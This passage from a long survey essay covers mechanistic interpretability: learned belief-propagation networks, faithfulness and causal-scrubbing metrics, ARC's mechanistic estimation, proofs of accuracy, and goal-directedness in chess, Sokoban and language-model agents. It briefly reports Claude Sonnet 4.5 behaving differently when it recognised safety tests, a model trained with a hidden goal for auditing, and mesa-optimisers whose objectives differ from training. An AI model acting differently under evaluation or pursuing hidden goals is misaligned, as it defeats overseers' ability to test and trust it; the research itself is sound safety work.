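In *Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks*, Yoon, Liao and colleagues (2019) kept the graph but let training determine the messages. Each node has a state of five numbers. At each of ten steps, a small neural network computes a five-number message for every edge, each node adds up its incoming messages, and a second network updates the node's state. After the last step, a third network turns each state into a probability.

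These networks were trained on 1,300 small problems covering 13 types of nine-node graph. On new graphs with 16 nodes, they beat belief propagation on every kind of graph with loops except those with a single loop, for which Weiss had already found an exact correction. On graphs with many loops, their error was often less than a tenth of belief propagation's.

Fei and Pitkow (2023) extended the approach to relations among three variables in *Generalization of Graph Network Inferences in Higher-Order Graphical Models*. Their network did better than belief propagation, even on the graphs where belief propagation converged. Their early networks often reached the right answer and then moved past it, because training had rewarded accuracy only at a fixed step. Fei and Pitkow fixed this by reading the answer at a random step during training. A network can therefore pass messages and give accurate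 answers without having learned a procedure that converges on them.

These networks are hard to interpret because nobody decided what their messages mean. In a min-sum decoder, every message is a log-odds, and researchers know what it should be if there are no loops. The five numbers in a learned message could stand for a probability, a count of how often evidence has gone round a loop, or a mixture with no simple name. These networks also have no built-in algorithm to compare the messages with, because they can't do inference once the learned part is switched off, unlike the hybrid, which still runs belief propagation.

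In belief propagation, for example, a node's message to a neighbor leaves out what it received from that neighbor. In one of the designs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the message network takes the states of both nodes as input. It could therefore learn to subtract what came from the neighbor, subtract only part of it, or do something else that works on the training graphs, and we can't tell which from the accuracy of the answers.

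The model uses the same message network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, on every edge. Researchers would need to explain this network only once, which makes the task easier than it is for a large transformer. Yoon and colleagues suggested looking for regularities in the learned algorithm but left this for later work.

Later transformer decoders move further from the textbook algorithm. They keep the parity-check structure but replace the message updates with learned attention, according to *Beam Search for Error-Correcting Codes via Conditional Diffusion* (2026). To find out whether such a decoder still runs something like belief propagation, researchers have to search its weights, as they would with any other transformer.

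Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025), in *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, tried to explain a recurrent network that decodes a quantum error-correcting code and has no built-in message passing. Its inputs included "flag" measurements, which warn that one fault may have spread to several qubits. They used Shapley values, which divide the credit for an answer among the inputs according to how much each one changes it on average. These values showed that the network first learned a simple strategy and only later one that could handle spreading faults. They also revealed flawed processing that made decoding worse, which Bödeker and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Shapley values can therefore help find flawed processing without a complete explanation of the network. But they measure only how much each input matters, so two networks that gave the same answers by different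 procedures would get the same scores.

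## How much of a network an explanation covers

Researchers usually sum up a partial explanation of a network in one percentage, but these percentages measure different things. For arithmetic in Llama3-8B, the 91% refers to labelled neurons and the 96% to performance, while the 75% for Othello-GPT refers to board patterns. A network can score well on all these measures and still contain a mechanism nobody has noticed, partly because of how researchers calculate them.

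### An average over ordinary inputs

Nikankin and colleagues calculate the faithfulness of a circuit $c$ as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $NL$ is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any answer. $M$ is the whole network, $c$ is the network with everything outside the circuit set to its average activity, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component set to its average. Subtracting $NL(\varnothing)$ removes the part of the score that the network gets without any information about the prompt. If $NL$ is 1 for $M$, 0.98 for $c$ and 0.5 for $\varnothing$, the faithfulness is $(0.98 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5)$, or 0.96.

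Suppose that a network also contains a mechanism that acts on one input in a million. If the circuit scores 0 on that input and reproduces the network perfectly on every other one, its average faithfulness is 0.999999. A circuit with a score of 0.96 could miss 40,000 such mechanisms.

Even that tiny loss would show up only if the test included the rare input. A random sample of 100 prompts, the number Nikankin and colleagues used for each operation, would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. For a 95% chance, researchers would need about three million prompts. The search for important components has the same weakness. If a neuron's activation is 10 on the rare input and 0 on all others, its average is 0.00001. Replacing its activation with that average changes almost nothing on ordinary inputs, so the neuron looks unimportant.

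An explanation can also fail on common inputs. To interpret a large language model, researchers often train a simpler network to imitate one of its layers, then study the imitation's features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested such imitations for five families of language models by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a small change to a sentence. They measured the overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, depending on the imitation. An overlap of 0.27 means only 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed on the list.

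In one example, the original sentence activated features about cultivating a pathogen, while a paraphrase activated features about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on those features would have blocked the original and allowed the paraphrase. Some of the change in features may reflect a real change in GPT-2's processing, because the model predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-word changes. But a score measured only on the original sentences would not have shown that the features changed.

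### Testing what the components are supposed to do

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit contains the right components. It doesn't test the description of those components, so two researchers could describe the same circuit in contradictory ways and report the same score. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) proposed a method for testing the description.

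Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which facts each component depends on. Researchers replace a component's activity with its activity on a random input for which those facts are the same. If the hypothesis is right, the replacement should make no difference. For example, the hypothesis might be that a neuron depends only on whether the result is between 150 and 180. Researchers can then run the network on 226 − 68 = 158 but give the neuron the activity it had on 200 − 35 = 165. If the neuron also responds to the last digit, its contribution will change and the network may do worse.

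Researchers make such replacements throughout the network and calculate the share of the loss that the hypothesis recovers:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{network}}}.$$

$L_{\text{network}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when researchers shuffle the network's outputs among the inputs. If these are 0.1, 0.4 and 3.1, the hypothesis recovers 2.7/3.0, or 90%. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes how the method helped refine explanations of two small networks, including one that classifies sequences of parentheses.

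A vague hypothesis can easily get a high score. If a researcher claims that every component depends on the entire input, the method allows no real replacements and the hypothesis scores 100%. Interpreting the score therefore requires considering how specific the hypothesis is. The score is also an average, so rare failures barely change it. If the replacements raise the loss by 10 on one input in a million, the average loss rises by 0.00001.

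### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Many claims that a network runs a particular algorithm rely on a different test, called causal abstraction. Researchers look for a map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables, such as the carry in 27 + 64. They then replace the activity that stands for the carry with the matching activity from another run, and check whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm. The map's score is the share of these swaps that give the predicted result.

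The result depends on how complicated the map is allowed to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activity, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activity and compute the carry itself, even if the network never does.

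Sutter and colleagues showed this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Untrained models cannot do this, yet flexible maps matched them to an algorithm for the task with a score of 100%. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The simplicity of the map is therefore part of the evidence, but they know of no principled way to weigh it against the score.

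Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. These can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, which may also be why searches for a carry in Llama3.1-8B failed. A more flexible map might well find one, but it would then be unclear whether the network or the map had computed the carry.

### When two explanations count as the same

Even when the map is limited, a network can have more than one correct explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that there is "no precise notion of a valid interpretation". They cite earlier work showing that one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms.

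They therefore studied the easier problem of deciding whether two networks share an explanation, without finding the explanation itself. Their method makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit. If a network's activity is at least as similar to the other network's as to that of its own variants, the two networks probably work in the same way. This comparison gives a score near 1 for networks that share an explanation and near 0 for networks that do not.

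To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs as transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its elements. All the variants were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguished them. The average score was 0.43 among the different sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task with John and Mary, two families of language models scored 0.73 and 0.92 within each family and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

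Researchers could use this method to compare a trained inference network with one they had programmed to run belief propagation, without first describing each neuron. But the method would be poor at finding rare patches, because it assumes that altering components outside the circuit leaves the explanation unchanged.

### Deducing a network's accuracy from its weights

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to explain neural networks, has a more demanding standard. An explanation should let researchers deduce a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. In January 2026, the center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks on which researchers can try this. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks.

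The Center calls such a deduction a mechanistic estimate. It can be as crude as estimating, without looking at the weights, that a network choosing between ten positions has an accuracy of 10%. One way to judge an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The other, called surprise accounting, is to measure how many coincidences the explanation behind it leaves unexplained.

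Surprise is measured in bits. A check with two equally likely results adds one bit, and a match that had one chance in 2,048 adds 11. The total is the surprise from all the checks in the explanation, plus any remaining surprise at the network's actual accuracy. The Center considers a network fully understood when this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. Listing the network's answers one by one would also establish its accuracy, but the total would usually be far higher.

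The Center has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number $x_t$ at a time and update a list of neurons $h_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t).$$

After the last number, another matrix turns the neurons into a score for each position.

#### Ten parameters

The smallest network that the Center describes in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. In an ideal version, which is easy to write by hand, the neurons contain $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$ after the network reads both numbers. For 3 and 5, these are 2 and 0, so the first position gets the higher score. For 5 and 3, they are 0 and 2, so the second position does.

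The trained network is slightly less tidy. The difference between its two scores is always

$$a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive, but their values depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the larger coefficient belongs to the number that makes the answer right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers are extremely close. The inputs that cause mistakes take up about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the $2\pi$ radians in a full circle, or one input in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate that the Center measured.

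The surprise comes from these checks:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to reach such high accuracy, so 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation it used. The explanation also needs only a few calculations, whereas random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be equally precise. But checking the regions one by one works only because there are so few of them, and their number grows exponentially with the number of steps.

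#### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several regions with one calculation. Their estimates are about as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure than for the smaller one. They also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

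#### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

With 16 neurons and ten numbers to read, the third network is 95.3% accurate and far harder to explain. The researchers did find a small, clean circuit in it. Two neurons, numbered 2 and 4, work almost independently of the rest. Neuron 2 holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, if it does. On the list 3, 7, 5 they behave approximately as follows:

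| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The sum is the largest number so far. Neurons 6, 7 and 1 use it to compute related quantities, such as the largest number when one recent number is left out. These are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. A hand-built network that uses all ten maxima of this kind is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 neurons, and most neurons in the trained network have no counterpart in it.

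Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many connections, and the researchers could not describe them as simply. Even the five clean neurons follow their descriptions only approximately, and the errors matter more as the neurons become more complex. Above all, the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. The circuit they describe is real, but the explanation is incomplete by the Center's standard.

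The Center challenged others to find a mechanistic estimate for this network that is as good as sampling. In the comments on *AlgZoo*, one reader modelled four neurons with an $R^2$ of 0.992, but had not looked at ten others. Another found that almost every ablation greatly reduced the accuracy, so there was no obvious part to ignore. That reader also showed that the network is linear if the set of active neurons at each step is fixed. These partial results are useful, but neither reader produced an estimate that meets the challenge.

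### Rare events without samples

The Center has made more progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues calculate how the distribution of activity changes from layer to layer. They track the averages, the correlations between neurons and, for greater precision, how the distribution departs from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, their method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed to reach the same error.

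The advantage is greatest for rare events. With $N$ samples, researchers learn almost nothing about an event whose probability is far below $1/N$, because it will probably never occur in the sample. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with similar compute, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$ to within 30%. It also notes that a dangerous event that is very rare in training may become much more common when the inputs change. Such estimates could therefore detect dangerous events that an average over test prompts would miss.

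So far, the method depends on the weights being random. Each neuron's activity then follows something close to a bell curve, and only the simplest departures from that curve matter. In a trained network, a few specific and more complicated departures can become important, and the method would need information about which ones to track. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal overview of work at the Alignment Research Center, says the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate.

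### Proofs and the unexplained residue

A mechanistic estimate may treat the unexplained part of a network as random noise. A proof of a lower bound on the network's accuracy has to allow for the worst case, so unexplained parts weaken the result more. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list.

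The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but for lists of four numbers between 0 and 63 it takes 16.8 million runs. An explanation can shorten the proof by covering many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations led to better guarantees.

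The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure added up. Suppose that the explained part of a network puts the right answer ahead by 5 points, and 100 unexplained terms can each change the lead by up to 0.1. If their signs are random and independent, together they will typically change the lead by about 1 point, and the answer stays right. But a proof cannot assume this. If all 100 terms reduce the lead, they can reduce it by 10 points and make the answer wrong, so the proof cannot guarantee the right answer. Studying each term more closely might rule this out, but it would make the proof longer.

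*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) applied the approach to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. The proofs took about a third as long as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. The explanation may still have been roughly right for the others, but it left too much unexplained to guarantee that accuracy.

Guarantees for language models are narrower still. Ladner and Althoff bounded how far a layer and its stand-in could differ, rather than a model's accuracy, across a region that includes every combination of synonym substitutions in a sentence. The gap grew in GPT-2's later layers, and deliberate attacks confirmed that this was not just a weakness of the proof method. Training a stand-in with the guarantee in mind cut the bound by about 90%. Even so, they could prove only that 2 or 3 of the 20 most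 active features would survive every substitution. They also had to treat each layer separately, because current methods cannot track such a region through the whole model.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue explanations this complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a pragmatic approach from an ambitious one. Pragmatic researchers choose problems that resemble future dangers and use whatever method works, including methods that ignore the network's internals. Ambitious researchers want a complete account of how the network computes its answers.

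The pragmatic side has more results in large models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised safety tests, so researchers found a direction in its activity that suppressed this recognition and observed how the model behaved without it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, to compare their methods. Neither project required a full explanation of the model. The size of the 432-parameter network also supports the pragmatic side, since Llama3-8B is nearly 20 million times larger.

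Supporters of the ambitious approach reply that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure. This objection is strongest when the aim is to show that something is absent. A team can show that a network has a hidden goal while understanding little else about it, but if the team finds no such goal, it may have looked in the wrong place. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that current methods fall far short of complete coverage and that detailed analysis of the largest models may be too expensive.

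The Alignment Research Center's aim, as Christiano (2026) describes it in *Returning to ARC*, is to find explanations of such models automatically, much as training finds the networks, rather than have people write them by hand. This assumes that every regular pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely, and that explaining a pattern is not much harder than finding it, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. Christiano puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%, and presents the work as a backup in case current safety methods fail.

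There may also be limits to what anyone can learn from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, inspecting them after training would not show how the network works. The Alignment Research Center overview therefore proposes watching the structure form during training. Nothing suggests that ordinary training scrambles networks like this, but if such scrambling is possible, no method of inspection can work on every network.

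Another response is to build networks that leave less to explain. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to make a network's parts easier to interpret by changing its architecture or training, though it is still unclear whether this can lead to complete understanding. The min-sum decoders are an unusually simple example of this approach, because researchers can put a firm limit on what a positive weight does to a message without first explaining the weight's value.

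## Whether a collection of heuristics can pursue a goal

A collection of heuristics might be able to pursue a goal. Pursuing a goal seems to require comparing possible futures, which no narrow rule does by itself. But narrow rules might together carry out a search, just as the separate checks in a constant-depth adder together carry out an exact algorithm. If heuristics could not pursue a goal, researchers could show that a network has no goals by showing that it consists of heuristics, without explaining the network completely.

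### Two definitions

Goal-directedness means choosing outputs because of the outcomes they would bring about. Researchers have defined this more precisely in two ways, one based on a network's internals and the other on its behaviour.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through options, such as moves or plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded.

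The second comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which is that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. For a single choice $d$ among $n$ actions in situation $s$, they assume that a system with the utility function $U$ would act with probabilities

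$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta U(d, s)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably it picks the better option. The score is the average of

$$\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}$$

over the system's actual choices, using the $\beta$ that fits them best. It measures how much better the goal predicts the choices than random guessing does.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, which makes the predicted probability 80% too.

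| Mouse's behaviour | Score |
|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| At random | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The last row scores as high as the first because $\beta$ can be negative, so a system that reliably avoids an outcome also counts as directed at it.

The two definitions can disagree about the same system. A mouse with two rules, "if the cheese is on the left, go left" and "if the cheese is on the right, go right", gets the highest possible score without ever comparing options. A mouse that searched for the best route and then moved at random would score 0, even though it had done a search.

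Each definition also has a weakness. The first requires finding a search and an objective among the weights, but the objective may not have a clear location. The behavioural score depends on which outcomes researchers measure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it can be misleadingly low if a system's goal concerns something nobody thought to measure. Conversely, any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly those responses, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative.

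Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse near a black hole falls in whichever way it goes, so its behaviour is the same whether or not falling in is its goal. They also ask how anyone could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it within a certain time. They conclude that a goal-directedness score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify a network's exact goal. It matters less for a narrower question, such as whether a network would change its estimate of harm if the estimate had different effects, because answering that doesn't require specifying the goal exactly.

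### Strong chess without a search program

Strong chess programs traditionally search through possible moves, replies and further moves. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a transformer could play without searching. The researchers used Stockfish, a very strong program that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. This gave them 15.3 billion training examples. The trained network has 270 million parameters. It receives a position and one legal move, and predicts the chance of winning if that move is played. Ordinary software runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction.

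The system reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

An observer who assumed that this system was trying to win would predict most of its moves well. The assumption works less well near the end of a game. When several moves all lead to a certain win, the system predicts almost equal chances of winning for each, and it may switch between ways of winning without completing any. It sometimes drew or lost such games. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them had predictions above 99%.

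The network only predicts the value of each move, and the software around it picks the move with the highest prediction. If the software picked the lowest, the same network would play to lose. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to name Stockfish's preferred move directly, so the software no longer compares the moves' values. With 9 million parameters, such a network solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one that predicted the value of each move. They attribute much of the gap to the move-naming network having fewer training examples.

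*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) calls the system "searchless", unlike Stockfish. The word describes the program around the network, and the network itself could still perform a search. Ruoss and colleagues mention this possibility when they report that performance improved with depth up to about 16 layers, since a deeper network has room for more search steps.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

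In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such a process in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine combines a network with a search program, but they studied only the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not, because simple rules were less likely to be enough for these.

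In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move because of what follows, its activity at h4 should matter before any piece has moved there. Jenner and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- They used activation patching, one square at a time, with activity from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any of the 61 squares not directly involved in the alteration or these two moves averaged 0.55.
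- One attention head often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single number that controls this link to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This was a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together.
- A probe could read where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

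This is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves, at least in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, so their results are not yet evidence that it searches.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of such a comparison. In puzzles with an alternative line of play, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found information about the fifth and seventh moves in the network, although probes read the seventh with low accuracy. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found was the most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but much less important in other puzzles.

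Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network using the features of simpler imitations of its layers. For each position, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's two highest-ranked moves. On average, only 7% of the features listed for a position appeared on both lists. They interpret this as parallel reasoning about the two moves. The small overlap is consistent with the network comparing options, but it is weaker evidence than Cruz's experiment, because the network is designed to compute each move's score from the squares where that move starts and ends. Some separation would appear even if the network scored each move with its own set of narrow rules.

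### When heuristics overrule the search

Leela's network also contains rules that interfere with its look-ahead. In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Switching off a feature that detects only whether White has a pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%. The pawn plays no part in the checkmate, but detecting it seems to make the network overestimate the need for defence.

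Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this kind of failure is common. They extended the logit lens to show which move the original Leela network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the move read from an intermediate layer was right but the network's final move was wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, though a probe could read the third move in at most 79% of them, compared with 90% of the puzzles the network solved. The right move was usually a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

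The likely cause is a preference for safe play in the last few layers. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had failed before and to fail 129 that it had solved. They don't know exactly how the network produces the preference, but the results are good causal evidence that it exists.

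Training would not have favoured safety here. The search that generates the network's training examples, when run on these positions, put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. The network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the right move above the position after the chosen one in 97% of the puzzles. An observer would predict these choices better by assuming that the network prefers safety than by assuming that it wants to win, while a researcher who found only the look-ahead would conclude that it was working towards a win. The same network therefore has different goals under the two definitions.

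### A plan built from local rules

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the inner workings of a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error. Nobody had programmed the network to plan, but earlier researchers had shown that it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

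The network stores 96 grids of numbers, called channels, that line up with the squares of the maze. In some channels, a high number at a square means that the player will push a box on that square to the right. Other channels represent pushes in the other directions or the player's movements. Taufeeque and colleagues use the term "path channels" for 59 of the 96 because together they hold the network's plan.

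The network builds the plan with small sets of weights, each covering a few neighbouring squares. Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target. The network first activates "right" next to the box and next to the target. One set of weights then copies "right" from each active square to the square on its right, and another copies it to the square on its left, until the two pieces of the path join. If a wall is in the way, the network puts a negative number there. The same weights copy that number back along the path, which erases the path and leaves room for a different route. When two directions are active at one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

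Every step is a narrow rule. For example, one rule is that a box that moves right from one square will often move right from the next. This rule is unreliable alone because it ignores walls and targets, but together the rules search for a route from both ends and backtrack when they reach an obstacle.

The experiments support this account fairly well. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%. Erasing it in only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered the share by 41.3%. Editing the box channels made the player take a chosen alternative move in 86.3% of attempts. When the researchers made the copying weights 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a maze of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on mazes of 10 by 10. However, they could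 not find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. It clearly builds and compares plans, but its objective is harder to locate. Training gave a small penalty for every step, and the network usually takes the shorter route, as expected. Yet its path channels contain no measure of length. The network chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends join first, and the researchers used this to make the player take the longer of two routes. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an objective represented inside the system. Here, part of the objective exists only in how quickly the rules work, so an auditor who looked for a stored preference for short routes would not find one.

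### Simple parts and complicated wholes

Some researchers believe that all of a network's computation consists of heuristics, an idea known as the heuristics hypothesis. Even if this is true, networks could still search or plan, because heuristics in one layer can use the results of heuristics in earlier layers. With enough heuristics, a network can approximate almost any function, including a search, and the Sokoban network is a good example of this.

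Supporters value the hypothesis mainly as a guide to interpretability. They hope to divide each computation into rules that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI. One objection is that a system made of simple parts can still be hard to understand. Someone could understand every logic gate in a computer without knowing what its program is for. Supporters reply that researchers would rarely need to understand so many rules at once.

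A related objection is that the hypothesis fits any possible finding, because any computation can be divided into small enough steps. It would make predictions if it included limits, for example that each heuristic depends directly on fewer than five others. Without such limits, a network can be called a bag of heuristics whether or not it has a goal. Researchers could understand the Sokoban network mostly because it applies the same few rules at every square and the intermediate results look like arrows on a map. Leela uses different rules for different types of position, and researchers still don't have a full description of how its look-ahead works.

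### Goals and distractions in a language model

The behavioural definition is hard to apply to language models, because a model may fail at a task through lack of ability rather than lack of a goal. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two by measuring what a model can do and then how fully it uses that ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt's team found goal-directedness to be distinct from performance and fairly consistent across tasks.

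Arghal and colleagues studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved through text mazes towards a marked square. It made fewer optimal moves in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. One would expect this if the model's moves depended on the route to the goal rather than on how a particular maze looked.

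They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without a key.

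The model therefore behaves as if it had both a goal and a heuristic that keys are worth collecting. Probes found a rough map inside the model of where the player and the goal were, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map. But the goal was in the prompt, so the experiment measures how well the model pursues an assigned goal. It is not evidence that the model has a goal of its own.

### Why prediction alone may not produce a goal

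None of these cases shows that an ordinary bag of heuristics is likely to have a goal. Leela, the chess transformer and the Sokoban network all learned tasks in which some moves are better than others because of what they lead to. A network that learns to add numbers has no such task, and neither does Othello-GPT, because it was trained on random games.

Training on a fixed set of examples strengthens a rule only if the rule makes the predictions more accurate. The network's answers can't change the examples, so shifting an answer for the sake of its effects would bring no benefit in training and would usually make the answer worse. MacDermott and colleagues similarly proved that their score is always zero for a goal that the system's outputs cannot affect. These are good reasons not to suspect that every unexplained rule serves a goal.

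The proof, however, applies to a system in a particular setting. Once people act on a network's predictions, its outputs affect the world, and the same weights could score above zero.

Training on fixed examples can also produce more than narrow rules. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained to imitate the results of an earlier version's searches, and it learned to look ahead because this helped it predict those results. A network that predicts what people write or do might similarly learn to work out their plans, and inference algorithms can compute plans too. Working out somebody else's plan is different from choosing an answer for its effects, but it requires much of the same computation. The case for expecting a network to have no goal is therefore strongest when nothing in the training data was chosen for its consequences, as in sums or random Othello games,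 and weaker when the data records the decisions of people or programs that were trying to achieve something.

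## What message passing plus patches can show about the absence of goals

If researchers found belief propagation at the core of an inference network, surrounded by a few hundred patches, they could still argue that the network has no goals. The argument would need four premises:

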